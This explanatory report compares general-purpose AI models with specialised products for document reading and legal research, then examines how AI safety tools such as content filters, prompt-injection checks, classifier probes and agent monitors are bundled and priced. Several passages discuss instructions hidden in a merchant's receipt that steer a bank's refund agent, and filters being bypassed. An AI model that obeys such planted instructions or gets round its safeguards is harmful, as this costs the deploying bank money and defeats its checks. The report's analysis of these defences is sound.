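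A dedicated document reader can also produce output in the format another program expects. Given a template for an invoice, OvisOCR3 fills in the fields and returns nothing else. Alibaba penalized it during training for inventing values that weren't on the page and for putting values in the wrong field. A person asking a chatbot about a PDF would hardly notice if the total came before the date, but a payment system might reject the record or pay the wrong amount.

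These readers are dedicated models, but their development relies heavily on general-purpose ones. Alibaba started OvisOCR3 from a small general-purpose model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, and trained it to imitate five larger models. Each of those had also begun as a general-purpose model and had learned one kind of document task. Better general-purpose models may therefore lead to better dedicated readers.

An independent vendor can't charge much for a document-reading model, because anyone can download OvisOCR3 or Youtu-Parsing-Omni for free. It can charge for running the model, connecting it to a customer's accounts or correcting the pages it gets wrong. It also competes with model developers such as Mistral and Alibaba, which have both general-purpose and separate OCR models. A task can therefore remain a separate product even when the same company supplies both kinds of model.

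### Which safety tools resemble document work

Chatting with a PDF was easy to absorb into general-purpose models because the user already had to show the document to a model. The answer was in the document, so OpenAI didn't need the customer's other records, whereas a legal research tool needs case law from elsewhere. Users who doubted an answer could also check it against the file. This check was imperfect, since someone who hasn't read a 200-page report won't know what a summary left out, but it let people judge for themselves whether the included feature was good enough.

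Separate tools lasted where a company had to process large volumes of documents cheaply or needed the results in a fixed format. In those cases nobody looks at most of the pages, so an error can go unnoticed until a supplier complains.

Safety tools have these features in different combinations. In the table, a "yes" in the first three columns favours absorption, and a "yes" in the last favours a separate component.

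| Safety tool | The model already receives the material | Users notice mistakes | No outside information needed | High volume or fixed format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing plainly harmful requests | Yes | Only wrongful refusals | Yes | No |
| Filtering every message | Yes | Only false alarms | Mostly | Yes |
| Checking tool results for prompt injection | Yes | Rarely | Mostly | Yes |
| Monitoring an agent's actions | Mostly | Rarely | No | Yes |
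| Red-teaming before launch | No | Rarely | No | Sometimes |
| Third-party audit | No | Rarely | No | No |

Refusing harmful requests is most like chatting with a PDF. The model already reads the request, and it can usually recognise a request for help with fraud from the text alone. A filter on all traffic is more like a tool that processes invoices. It may stay a separate component for years because a small model does the job cheaply, but the platform can still include it for free.

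It is harder to say whether prompt-injection checks belong in the model or in a separate product. The model reads the merchant's receipt in the bank example, so the developer can train it to ignore instructions hidden there. But the bank also wants a yes or no within a fraction of a second, in a form its software can use, before the agent issues a refund. This gives the bank a good reason to run a separate check even if the model has become fairly reliable.

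Agent monitoring depends on facts that no document or conversation contains, such as which employees may approve a payment. A general-purpose model can use these facts once it has them, just as GPT-4 could use solved exam questions in its prompt. Somebody still has to collect the facts, keep them up to date and connect the monitor to the bank's systems. AI PDF and ChatPDF survived by doing similar work around a model, though on a much smaller scale.

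The biggest difference from document analysis is that users rarely see a safety tool's worst mistakes. If a model gives an accountant the wrong notice period, the accountant can check it against the contract. A bank may never learn that its filter missed an attack.

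## How legal work moved into general models, and what stayed outside

A legal question often depends on statutes and court decisions that the client never sent, and a mistake can lose the client a case. Legal AI products therefore have more parts than the tools that answered questions about a single PDF. General-purpose models have taken over some of those parts much faster than others.

### The five layers of a legal AI product

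Suppose a client bought securities in California through an unlicensed broker and asks its law firm whether it can undo the purchase. An AI product that helps the firm answer can have five layers.

1. The model reads the question, reasons about it and drafts an answer.
2. Prompts and workflow tell the model what to do and in what order, such as working out which law applies before it starts searching.
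3. A database supplies the statutes and court decisions. Most of the law is public, but Thomson Reuters, which owns the research service Westlaw, and its rival LexisNexis license collections that their staff organise and update.
4. A citation check confirms that each source exists, supports the sentence it follows and is still good law.
5. A lawyer takes responsibility for the advice, and the client can hold the firm to account if it is wrong.

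Model developers supply the first layer and can easily write the second. The third requires a licence or years of collecting. Lawyers who skip the fourth can embarrass themselves in court. Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), a test of legal research products, cites more than 370 reported cases worldwide in which AI-prepared court papers contained invented citations or faulty analysis.

### Why Harvey changed models

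The first legal assistants of this kind appeared in early 2023. According to Vals AI's *Vals Legal AI Report* (2025), the start-up Harvey announced a partnership with the law firm Allen & Overy that February, and the legal research company Casetext launched CoCounsel a month later. Thomson Reuters now owns CoCounsel and runs it on general-purpose models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, using different models for different kinds of task.

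Harvey tried a custom model first. Its founders had started by showing lawyers GPT-3's answers to 100 questions from tenants and landlords, and the lawyers would have sent 86 of the answers to a client unedited. Case law research was harder. Fine-tuning existing models didn't work well enough, and giving them a search tool helped only with simple questions. OpenAI's *Harvey* describes how the two companies then trained a custom model on case law, first from Delaware and then from the whole United States, adding the equivalent of 10 billion tokens. Lawyers at ten of the largest firms compared its answers with GPT-4's and preferred the custom model's 97% of the time, usually because they were longer and covered more of the relevant cases.

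Harvey's lead over general-purpose models didn't last. In 2024, Harvey found that OpenAI's o1 beat other general-purpose models on legal tasks but still did worse than Harvey's specialised models. In May 2025, Harvey (2025) reported that seven models, three of them from companies other than OpenAI, had overtaken its original system on BigLaw Bench, its own set of legal tasks. Harvey added models from Anthropic and Google to its product.

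This is weaker evidence than it looks that a specialist model lost to general ones. The seven models ran inside Harvey's systems, with Harvey's adjustments, so the test compared whole products. Harvey also didn't say that the case-law model had lost, or what had become of it. It said it made the change because general-purpose models had become good enough at basic legal reasoning that adding a new one took little work, and because they had different strengths. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, was excellent at drafting but struggled to prepare for trial because it reasoned poorly about rules of evidence such as hearsay. Such weaknesses matter more in long assignments, since a system that gets 80% of the work right at each of three steps gets only about half of it right overall.

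Later scores for the models on their own are better evidence that they had absorbed the first layer. Harvey's *Expanding BigLaw Bench* (2026) reports that scores rose from 60% for the GPT-4o generation to 90% for the GPT-5 generation.

By March 2026, Harvey's reasons for using several model suppliers had also become partly commercial. *Why Harvey is Multi-Model by Design* (Grupen, 2026) explains that Harvey can switch work to another model during an outage, let a law firm exclude a supplier it distrusts, and press all its suppliers to accept the same rules on client data. A model developer can't easily match this without selling its competitors' models, but a cloud platform that hosts several developers' models can.

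In August 2026 Harvey resumed training models with Tenet, which it built from Kimi K3, an open-weight general-purpose model. Harvey and a collaborator gave the model about 1,750 practice assignments, each with a request from a law firm partner, a set of documents and an expert's marking scheme. Another AI model graded the work. The training took two months on about 150 Nvidia processors.

Harvey tested Tenet on its Legal Agent Benchmark, where passing a task requires meeting all of its criteria, about 50 on average. Tenet passed almost twice as many tasks as Kimi K3, a gain of nine percentage points, which implies that it still failed about four in five. A second trained model, which extracts information from up to 10,000 documents at a time, scored 12.1 points higher on citation quality than the strongest alternatives, at about a tenth of the cost per answer. Fireworks AI, which helped train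 Tenet, says the gains carried over to tests not used in training.

Tenet is still a research preview, but Harvey's return to training suggests that a specialist can lose its advantage on basic reasoning and find a new one in long assignments or low-cost bulk work, as the small document-reading models did. Harvey also avoids much of the cost that Bloomberg paid, because it starts from a free general-purpose model.

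### The plugins and the share prices

On 30 January 2026, Anthropic released 11 open-source plugins for Claude Cowork, a tool that lets Claude carry out tasks on the files in a folder. One plugin reviewed contracts, sorted non-disclosure agreements and tracked compliance. Damien Behan of the law firm Brodies told Goodman, in *How legal tech and Anthropic are responding to the SaaSpocalypse*, that this plugin was effectively a set of prompts that anyone could download and use with any language model. Anthropic had given away the second of the five layers.

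Shares in legal information companies fell heavily the following Tuesday, 3 February. The reported falls differ mainly because journalists wrote at different times of day. The intraday figures below come from eWEEK's *Anthropic's Legal AI Tool Debut Hits European Data Company Shares* (2026) for Thomson Reuters and from City AM's *Anthropic's new AI legal tool wipes billions off European data stocks* for RELX and Wolters Kluwer. The full-day figures come from Morningstar's *Thomson Reuters, RELX, and Wolters Stocks Crushed*.

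| Company | Fall at some point in the day | Fall over the full day |
|---|---|---|
| Thomson Reuters | Nearly 18% | 16% |
| RELX, owner of LexisNexis | Nearly 11% | 14% |
| Wolters Kluwer | Nearly 9% | 13% |

The two European companies kept falling through the day. *Relx, Wolters Kluwer tumble on Claude legal plug-in* (Indyk and Masoni) reported RELX down 7% and Wolters Kluwer down 7.2%, probably shortly before City AM took its figures. eWEEK also reported that LegalZoom, which sells legal services online, fell 19.2%. That is probably an intraday figure too, since the same article reported a larger fall for Thomson Reuters than its loss at the close.

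A share price reflects what investors expect a company to earn over many years, so it can fall a long way before any customer leaves. Suppose a company makes a profit of $100 million a year, and investors expect that to grow by 4% a year forever and want a return of 9%. A standard formula divides the profit by the difference between the two rates, which values the company at $2 billion. If investors cut their growth forecast to 3%, the value drops by 17% to $1.67 billion, even though the company has the same customers and the same profit. Thomson Reuters shares fell by about that much. Michael Kennedy of the law firm Addleshaw Goddard interpreted the February falls this way, telling Goodman that investors were probably betting against the companies' growth, not their survival.

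Share prices are also poor evidence of what changed investors' minds. Earlier that week, National Bank of Canada had cut its target price for Thomson Reuters from C$300 to C$190 (Marchese, 2026, *Thomson Reuters Shares Slide After Anthropic Unveils AI Tool Targeting Legal-Workflow Business*), and the shares had already lost almost half their value in a year. They jumped 11% in late February. Thomson Reuters' chief product officer credited the news that CoCounsel had reached a million users, while Goodman credited the partnerships with Anthropic that Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis displayed at about the same time. Either explanation, or both, could account for the rise.

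Anthropic went further on 12 May, when it launched Claude for Legal with 12 plugins for different practice areas and 20 connectors that let Claude use other companies' products. Activant Capital's *Legal AI* (2026) lists Westlaw, CoCounsel and Harvey among those products.

### Testing ChatGPT against legal products

A 2025 study by Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI products, is the most useful direct comparison of a general-purpose chatbot with specialised legal products. Law firms supplied 200 questions about US law, with reference answers. In July 2025, Vals AI put the questions to ChatGPT and to three legal research products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage. A group of lawyers answered the same questions using any research tools they liked except generative AI. At least two lawyers or law librarians then graded each response without knowing where it came from.

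Accuracy made up half of the score, and the quality of the cited sources made up 40%. The last 10% depended on whether a lawyer could send the answer to a client as it stood. LawNext (2025) reported these results:

| | Accuracy | Quality of sources |
|---|---|---|
| Three legal products, average | 80% | 76% |
| ChatGPT | 80% | 70% |
| Lawyers without generative AI | 71% | – |

The three legal products scored between 79% and 81% for accuracy, so choosing any of them over ChatGPT would barely have changed how often the answer was right. The gap in sources adds only 2.4 points to the total score, but it may matter much more to a lawyer who has to defend an answer in court. Vals AI concluded that access to a legal database makes a product different, even if most of the database is public.

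One question was how many US states require hospitals to use a standard application form for financial assistance. ChatGPT correctly identified two states whose rules were then in force, but it cited an article instead of the laws. The legal products missed at least one state, and none mentioned Colorado, which had recently repealed its rule. ChatGPT searches the open web, which helps with recent changes, while legal products often search only their own databases so that their citations are more reliable.

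The question about the unlicensed broker also came from this test. The lawyers scored 100% on it, while the AI products scored between 3% and 80% because some of them mistook it for a question about real estate. But the AI products beat the lawyers on three quarters of the test's questions.

Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis, the biggest legal research companies, did not take part in the test, and vLex withdrew its product before publication, as the rules allowed. A company that expects a poor score has a reason to withdraw, although vLex said the test did not suit products for large organisations. The test left out the follow-up questions a lawyer would normally ask, and it gave the products a hint about which jurisdiction to search. Vals AI has business relationships with at least one participant.

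The study compares AI products with a control group of unaided lawyers, who took an average of 23 minutes per question. It can't measure how much a lawyer gains by using one of these products. A firm choosing between Alexi and ChatGPT would need to know how well its lawyers work with each, and those lawyers might correct many of the mistakes the test counted.

Tests from 2026 include newer models but only general-purpose ones, so they don't update that comparison. In October, the top three models on Vals AI's *LegalBench* (2026), a collection of legal reasoning tasks, scored about 88%, within 0.3 points of one another. Vals AI's *Immigration Bench* (2026) was harder. The best model, Claude Fable 5.1, scored 75.44% on 262 questions about US immigration law, at $2.11 per question.

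Percipient's *New Study* (2026) suggests that the choice of model matters most for difficult work. Nine of ten model variants scored within eight points of one another on document review, but scores for insurance coverage analysis differed by up to 37 points. Percipient sells legal services and helps clients assess AI, so it gains if buyers think the choice is hard. Still, the pattern fits Harvey's experience and gives law firms some reason to pay a company that picks the right model for each task.

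### Which layers lawyers pay for

In March 2026, Thomson Reuters' chief product officer argued in *Legal AI is splitting in two* (Wong, 2026) that lawyers are not paying for the model. A company's top lawyer had tried using Claude to review contracts and found it drawing on Wikipedia. Wong argued that Claude was intelligent enough for the job but had no authoritative legal source to consult. Thomson Reuters employs thousands of legal experts to organise the law, and Wong said its legal collection had cost billions of dollars over several decades.

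Wong distinguished legal work that requires case law, such as researching an unsettled point of law or preparing any document a lawyer will have to defend, from work that doesn't, such as comparing a contract with a company's own rules. Wong accepted that Anthropic's plugin did the second kind extremely well. On this view, the plugin threatened start-ups such as Harvey and its closest rival, Legora, but not Thomson Reuters. Artificial Lawyer also argued, in *Claude Crash Impact on Thomson Reuters + LexisNexis is Irrational* (2026), that investors were wrong to sell shares in the companies that own legal data.

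Those who took the plugin more seriously pointed to Anthropic's change of role. The legal technology journalist Bob Ambrogi, whom Goodman quotes, wrote that vendors had assumed their model supplier would stay neutral, and that Anthropic was now bundling the model with the workflow and going straight to their customers. In August, Law360 Pulse's *Knock Knock. Big Tech Is Here. Is Legal Tech Ready?* (2026) described a general shift among large technology companies from supplying legal vendors to competing with them.

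Both sides therefore expected the second layer to become cheap, and disagreed mostly about how much protection the third provides. If Claude failed in Wong's Wikipedia example only because it had no legal database, it might do well once connected to one, and its users have been able to connect it to Westlaw since May. Fortune (2026) pointed out that Thomson Reuters now both supplies law to Claude and sells AI products that compete with it. Thomson Reuters could lose CoCounsel sales to Anthropic and still charge for Westlaw. Wong's argument is a good defence of the database, but a much weaker defence of the assistant that Thomson Reuters sells on top of it.

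Anthropic's legal plugin is free, but Anthropic says that a licensed attorney must review its output. *Anthropic's Claude Legal Plugin* (2026) reports that some practitioners call the time this takes a "verification tax". Suppose a lawyer needs 60 minutes to review a contract alone and 25 minutes to check the plugin's review of it. A paid product that links every comment to its source might cut the checking to 15 minutes. At $300 an hour, the ten minutes saved are worth $50, so the firm could pay up to that much per contract for better citations, even if the two products' drafts were equally good.

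### What revenue and funding have shown since

By November 2026, sales did not yet show general-purpose models taking customers from legal products. Thomson Reuters' revenue rose 10% in the third quarter, to $1.83 billion, and the company raised its growth forecast for the year. The Business Times' *Thomson Reuters posts higher Q3 revenue, lifts 2026 forecast* (2026) quoted an analyst who saw no sign yet that newer AI companies were slowing it down. Revenue in its legal division rose 9%, according to Sci-Tech Today's *Thomson Reuters Corporation Q3 2026 Earnings* (2026). Karpmyr's *Lexisnexis* (2026) reported that AI products made up 90% of new sales at LexisNexis by July, and that legal was RELX's fastest-growing division.

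These figures are weaker evidence about renewals. Recurring revenue made up 88% of Thomson Reuters' sales in the quarter, but a law firm halfway through a three-year contract adds to recurring revenue even if it has decided to leave. A renewal rate would be better evidence, though it might take a few years to show a change.

Competition from AI could also hurt a company by raising its costs. The profit margin in Thomson Reuters' legal division fell from 49% to 46.6%, partly because of spending on AI. However, the division also had $22 million of severance costs, equal to 2.8% of its revenue for the quarter, which could account for the whole fall if the margin includes them.

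Investors were still worried about the spending. Li and Soni (2026) reported in *Le chiffre d'affaires de Thomson Reuters progresse* that the shares were down 7% during trading on the day of these results, and Sci-Tech Today reported a fall of about 9.9% for the day. Before that day, the shares had recovered most of their earlier losses, going from 33% down for the year in early February to 6.3% down at the start of November.

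The start-ups that Wong and eWEEK considered most exposed have grown even faster. Harvey raised $200 million at an $11 billion valuation in March, seven weeks after the sell-off (Harvey, 2026). The law firm Latham & Watkins (2026), in its advice on a later acquisition, noted that Harvey had added more than $100 million of annual recurring revenue in the second quarter. By September Harvey had raised another $550 million at a $15.6 billion valuation, according to The Next Web's *Harvey closes a $550M round at a $15.6bn valuation*. Realtid's *AI-bolaget som tar över advokatjobben värderas till 140 miljarder* put Harvey's recurring revenue at more than $400 million a year and its customers at over 3,000, up from 1,300 in March. Legora had passed $100 million in annual revenue.

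Harvey's revenue is better evidence than its funding. Its valuation is about 39 times its yearly revenue, so it depends on what investors expect, as Thomson Reuters' share price did in February. Even the revenue could mislead, because a market growing this quickly can hide losses to a free product. Many firms may be paying for Harvey while also trying Claude, and some may later drop one.

Lawyers have so far kept buying separate products, even though the developer of a leading model offers a free plugin. Harvey and Thomson Reuters are also moving into the first layer. Thomson Reuters now sells access to its own model, Thomson, and its chief executive expected to announce the large law firm Skadden as a customer in November.

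### The same layers in a safety tool

A safety tool can be divided in much the same way. The last column gives the likely answer for a tool that protects the bank's customer-service agent.

| Layer | Legal product | Safety tool | Can the model developer give it away? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Drafts the advice | Judges whether a message or action is harmful | Yes |
| Prompts and workflow | Steps for reviewing a contract | Instructions for a filter, scripts for red-teaming | Yes |
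| Data and integration | Case law, the firm's own files | Records of attacks, the bank's refund rules | Some of the attack records, but not the bank's rules |
| Checking | Looking up each citation | Measuring missed attacks and false alarms on the bank's traffic | Only the software for it |
| Responsibility | The law firm | The bank | No |

The second layer, the instructions that tell a general-purpose model what counts as harmful, is the easiest for a vendor to lose. Careful instructions can be valuable, since longer ones raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy by 10 percentage points in one of the BELLS-O trials. But a developer can publish similar instructions for free, as Anthropic did for contracts. Kennedy thought a contract tool with generic prompts would now be hard to sell even at £10 per user. A safety start-up whose product consists mainly of prompts has the same problem.

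Data probably protects a safety vendor less than it protects Thomson Reuters. A court decision can remain binding for a century, so a collection of decisions gains value as it grows. Records of last year's attacks lose value because attackers change their methods. The model developer can also collect attacks from everyone who uses its model. However, a vendor whose customers use several models may see attacks that no single developer sees.

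Neither supplier starts out with the bank's refund rules, so a vendor can charge for turning them into limits that software can enforce, even when the filter itself is free. Harvey does similar work for law firms and said it would spend part of its March funding on engineers who work alongside customers.

Safety tools are harder to check than legal ones. Anyone can look up whether a court case exists, and opposing lawyers have a strong incentive to do so. No register lists the attacks a filter missed, so the bank has to build a test from its own traffic or pay someone to do it. A vendor can also save the bank money by raising fewer false alarms, just as better citations save a lawyer time. In the example of ten million answers a day, two good filters differed by about $110,000 a day in the cost of reviewing what they flagged.

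Harvey acquired Guardrails AI in September 2026. Guardrails AI's open-source framework for controlling AI agents gets more than 250,000 downloads a month, and the company had also built a simulator in which artificial users try to make an agent go wrong. Harvey (2026) said the team would work on the reliability of Harvey's own agents. Since anyone could already download the framework, Harvey was presumably paying mostly for the people and their testing experience. A safety tool can therefore also become part of a deployer's product, and in this case law firms pay for it as part of Harvey's price.

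Responsibility normally stays with the law firm or the bank, but a software company can take it on if it accepts the consequences. In February 2026 the regulator of solicitors in England and Wales authorised LawFairy, a law firm that consists almost entirely of software. According to Goodman, it uses generative AI to talk to clients but determines legal outcomes with rules that people have validated in advance, and it prepares anything that needs judgement for transfer to a traditional firm. A safety vendor could similarly take responsibility for the part of its work that follows fixed rules, for example by promising to repay any refund above £50 that the agent issues without a human's approval. It could hardly guarantee that its filter will catch every hidden instruction in a merchant's receipt.

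## How safety tools are packaged and priced

In late 2026 the bank could put a free filter on its chatbot, rent one from a cloud provider for roughly $20 to $600 a month, or buy a security company's plan listed at $74,000 a year. The developer of the bank's model might also be running safeguards without charging for them separately.

### List prices

The table covers tools that check text. Amazon's prices come from AWS's *Amazon Bedrock*, Google's from Google Cloud's *Model Armor*, and Check Point's from its listing on Amazon's software marketplace. Microsoft's price comes from *AI Content Safety*, a guide to Azure costs by the software company Turbo360.

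| Tool | List price | As of |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | Free | November 2026 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, run by the deployer | Free to download | October 2025 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, run by Amazon | $0.07 per million tokens read, $0.20 per million written | August 2026 |
| Google's Model Armor | 2 million tokens a month free, then $0.10 per million | August 2026 |
| Amazon's content filter | $0.15 per 1,000 text units | August 2026 |
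| Amazon's filter for sensitive information | $0.10 per 1,000 text units | August 2026 |
| Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety | $0.38 per 1,000 text records | August 2026 |
| Check Point's guardrails | $74,000 a year for 10 million requests | November 2026 |

A text unit and a text record are both blocks of up to 1,000 characters. A token is about four characters, so a million tokens fill about 4,000 blocks. Google's price therefore works out at 2.5 cents per 1,000 full blocks, a sixth of what Amazon charges for its content filter. The gap is wider for short messages because Amazon bills a 200-character question as a full text unit.

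Cloud filters used to cost much more. *Introducing Azure AI Content Safety* (Zarfati, 2023) announced a launch price of $0.75 per 1,000 records for Microsoft's service, about twice the 2026 price. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails reduces pricing by up to 85%* (2024) announced cuts of 80% for the content filter and 85% for the filter for forbidden topics. Both fell to $0.15, which implies earlier prices of $0.75 and $1, and both were still $0.15 in August 2026. After the 2024 cuts, a vendor that set its prices against Amazon's could have charged only a fraction of what it had before.

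### Safeguards inside the model's price

Some developers pay to run classifiers alongside their models and recover the cost, if at all, through the price of the model. Anthropic, for example, uses a linear probe to screen every exchange and a more powerful classifier to examine the suspicious ones.

The probe adds almost no computation because it uses activations the model has already computed. It multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. *Constitutional Classifiers++* gives a figure of about 377,000 operations per token for Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model, based on 46 layers with 4,096 numbers each and two operations per number. By the usual rule of two operations per parameter, the model needs about 54 billion operations per token. Even a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many as the probe.

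In Anthropic's tests, its first classifiers, which had no probe, cut the success rate of attempts to get round Claude's safeguards from 86% to 4.4%. Anthropic says they added 23.7% to computing costs, while the new system adds about 1%. If the bank pays $6,000 a month for its model and Anthropic spends half of that on computing, the first version would add $711 a month to Anthropic's costs and the new one about $30, an amount hardly worth billing separately.

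Google DeepMind has found similar savings. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a review of research from January 2026, DeepMind's probes did at least as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose model instructed to do the same sorting, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Sending 8% of the traffic to Flash for a second check produced fewer errors than having Flash check everything.

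OpenAI has used safety layers that need more computing. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes small, fast classifiers that pick out anything touching on subjects such as biology or self-harm. A larger model called Safety Reasoner then compares that material with a written policy. In some launches, safety reasoning took up to 16% of all computing. It therefore added up to 19% to the computing used for everything else, nearly as much as Anthropic's first classifiers added. OpenAI treats some of this extra computing as part of launching a model. It often starts a new model with strict policies and a lot of checking, then adjusts the policies as it learns how people use the model.

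In December 2026 Anthropic said that it also runs monitors based on interpretability tools in production.

Customers pay for a model's built-in safeguards through its price, whether or not they need them. Anthropic's probes, for example, are designed to detect requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which few of a bank's customers will make. A bank using the model therefore helps pay for protection against misuse by others, and still needs a separate check for its own refund rules.

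### Free filters

OpenAI's moderation service is the simplest of these to adopt. A deployer can now request moderation scores in the same call that generates an answer, so it doesn't need to connect a second service. The service is free but rate-limited, and checks don't count towards a customer's monthly usage limits. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) attributes the free access to a commitment to making AI safer in general.

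The service has large gaps for the bank's purposes. OpenAI lists categories for harassment, hate, illicit acts, self-harm, sexual content and violence, but none covers prompt injection or a leaked account number. The model also generates its answer regardless of the scores, so the bank's own software has to handle them. If the chatbot displays its answer word by word, the scores arrive only after the full answer, when the customer may already have read it. In BELLS-O, the service caught only 74% of harmful requests.

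The bank also has to keep checking the free service, because OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the underlying model and warns that customers who set their own score thresholds may need to adjust them.

The deployer of gpt-oss-safeguard chooses the policy, and the model reads it each time it checks a text. It then outputs a verdict on whether the text breaks the policy, along with its reasoning. The bank could write that no answer may promise a refund above £50, and change the figure the next day by editing one line. An ordinary classifier is trained on thousands of labelled examples, without the policy itself, so changing the policy requires new examples and more training.

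OpenAI made gpt-oss-safeguard by further training its open-weight gpt-oss models, in versions with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. On an internal test that counted a judgement as correct only if it was right under every policy supplied, both versions beat the much larger gpt-5-thinking. On ToxicChat, a public collection of chatbot queries, both did slightly worse than gpt-5-thinking. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can be more accurate than these models, and that their reasoning takes too much time and computing to use on everything a large platform publishes.

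Publishing the parameters lets attackers practise against the filter on their own machines. David Krueger, who researches AI safety at Mila, told Fortune that publication would make such classifiers easier to bypass (Nolan 2025, *OpenAI’s new safety tools*). Others interviewed for the article thought the release worthwhile anyway. Vasilios Mavroudis of the Alan Turing Institute expected open scrutiny to produce stronger defences in the long run. Robert Trager of Oxford said that determined attackers would succeed regardless, because a method he had come across by chance got past every major developer's safeguards about 95% of the time. If he is right, a free filter mainly stops people who don't try very hard, which probably includes most of those who misuse a bank's chatbot.

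Amazon will also run the model, charging for the computing but nothing extra for the safety training. In Sydney, where AWS publishes prices for both models, the 20-billion-parameter safeguard model costs the same per input token as the general-purpose model it came from, and a third less per output token.

### One deployer's monthly bill

Suppose the bank's chatbot handles 400,000 exchanges a month. A typical message has 400 characters, or 100 tokens, and a typical answer has 1,600 characters, or 400 tokens. For each exchange, the model reads the message, the bank's instructions and the earlier conversation, which total 3,000 tokens. At the standard price of Claude Sonnet 5 on Amazon's platform, $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written, the model costs $6,000 a month.

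The bank wants to check every message and every answer.

| Option | What the bank pays for | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | Nothing | $0 |
| Google's Model Armor | 198 million tokens beyond the free allowance | $20 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, run by Amazon | 1 billion tokens read, 160 million written | $102 |
| Amazon's guardrails | 1.2 million text units, each checked for harmful content and sensitive information | $300 |
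| Azure AI Content Safety | 1.2 million records checked for harm, 400,000 for attacks | $608 |
| Check Point's guardrails | 800,000 requests, within a plan for 10 million a year | $6,167 |

The gpt-oss-safeguard row is based on a 1,000-token policy, which the model reads twice per exchange, and 200 tokens of reasoning for each check. The bank could avoid Amazon's fee by downloading the model for free and hosting it. But a processor running day and night at $2.39 an hour, the price Waibl and colleagues recorded, costs about $1,745 a month, which is more than any of the cloud filters at this volume.

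The cloud providers' filters add between 0.3% and 10% to the cost of the model, while Check Point's plan doubles it at list price. Check Point also offers custom quotes, so a large buyer may well pay less. Unlike the cheapest options here, the plan includes premium support and blocks unauthorised tool calls as well as harmful text. But at 20 times Amazon's price, it is hard to justify for a buyer who only wants a text filter.

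Fewer false alarms could be such a reason. These prices exclude the bank's staff time, and at the rates in the earlier example, each flagged exchange costs about 17 cents to review. A filter that flags 1% of exchanges creates $667 of review work a month, which is more than any cloud provider charges for the filter. But to make up for its higher price than Amazon's filter, Check Point's tool would have to save the bank about 35,000 reviews a month, or one for every 11 exchanges. The tool, then called Lakera Guard, flagged a fifth of harmless requests in BELLS-O on its default settings, so the bank should test it on its own traffic before counting on any saving.

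Check Point charges by the request and Amazon by the length of the text, so if Check Point sets no limit on length, its plan is cheaper than Amazon's for texts above about 30,000 characters. An agent that reads whole contracts could easily send such texts. This may be why some vendors are changing how they charge. Palo Alto Networks sold its Prisma AIRS filter by the call, and AWS still listed it that way in November 2026, without publishing the rate. But Palo Alto Networks' *Token-Based Licensing for Prisma AIRS AI Runtime API* describes a newer licence priced per billion tokens a month.

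Long text can also make an optional check cost more than the basic ones. Amazon's grounding check tests whether an answer agrees with its source, and Amazon charges for the combined length of the source, question and answer. If the bank's chatbot draws each answer from a 10,000-character policy document, the check uses 12 text units per exchange and costs $480 a month, on top of the $300 for the other two filters.

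### Add-ons to security and office suites

Large companies often buy safety tools bundled with other products. A subscription to Google's Security Command Center includes Model Armor for up to 3 billion tokens a month. That allowance would cost $300 a month at list price, so Google gives up little revenue by including it. Subscriptions to the Gemini Enterprise app also include Model Armor.

Microsoft charges separately for the monitoring tool in its Defender security suite. The price has been $0.80 per million tokens since August 2025, according to *New innovations to protect custom AI applications with Defender for Cloud* (Shiran_H, 2025). If the bank ran its chatbot on Azure and Microsoft counted everything the model read and wrote, the bill would be about $1,090 a month. Unlike the filters in the table, this tool monitors patterns of use and alerts the security team. It can detect someone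 running up the bank's computing bill with thousands of questions that would each pass a text filter.

Microsoft sells Agent 365, its product for managing a company's AI agents, both on its own and as part of the E7 version of its office suite. Agent 365 alone costs $15 per user per month, according to schneider.im's *Microsoft 365 E7*. E7 costs $99 per user per month, compared with $60 for E5, the next version down, according to Miller (2026) in *Microsoft 365 E7 Suite Available*. The extra $39 covers Agent 365, the Copilot assistant and the Entra Suite identity and access tools. Added to E5 separately, the three would cost $54.

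The discount is $15, the same as the price of Agent 365. A company that already wanted Copilot and Entra Suite therefore gets Agent 365 for free, which makes it hard for other vendors to compete on price. There may be few such companies. Miller, an analyst at the advisory firm Directions on Microsoft, reports little customer interest in Entra Suite and suggests that Copilot's appeal has also been limited. For a company that wants only agent management, E7 is a very expensive way to get it.

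Miller also warns that the $99 may not be the whole price. Microsoft increasingly sells a product per user and later adds charges for using particular features. Miller expects Microsoft to eventually press companies to buy E7 for all their staff, on the grounds that everyone benefits from well-managed agents.

Testing before launch has so far stayed more expensive than filtering. Check Point charges $52,000 a year for 1,000 red-teaming scans, or $52 each. Its plan for controlling how employees use AI costs $100 per user, and a browser-only version costs $44.

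### Why developers include safety tools

Developers have the strongest reason to include a safeguard when they would suffer from the harm it prevents. If somebody used Claude to make a biological weapon, the damage to Anthropic's reputation, and perhaps its legal liability, would be much the same whichever company's product the attacker had used. Anthropic would therefore not want a deployer to save money by leaving out the filter for biological weapons. If Claude wrongly approved a refund at a bank, the bank would lose money but Anthropic would hardly be affected. OpenAI's safeguards fit this pattern. Its extra layers cover biology and self-harm, and its moderation service covers harms that almost any customer would want to avoid.

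Safety features can also help sell a model. Nolan reported that some people, whom he didn't name, questioned whether OpenAI had released gpt-oss-safeguard partly to blunt one of Anthropic's advantages, its models' reputation among business customers for stronger safety controls. Nolan also suggested that OpenAI may have been trying to win over some of those customers. OpenAI referred Fortune to its announcement, which said that it had developed the approach for its own use and wanted feedback from other researchers. OpenAI could have had both motives. A free download earns it nothing directly, and the tool works just as well with Claude, so any commercial benefit would have to come through reputation.

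For a company like Microsoft, a management tool can also tie customers to the rest of its platform. Miller compares the identity system behind Agent 365 to Active Directory, the older Microsoft system that made it hard for companies to leave Windows. Once a company has registered hundreds of agents and their permissions with Microsoft, moving them elsewhere would take a lot of work. Microsoft could accept a low price for Agent 365 in return for keeping those customers.

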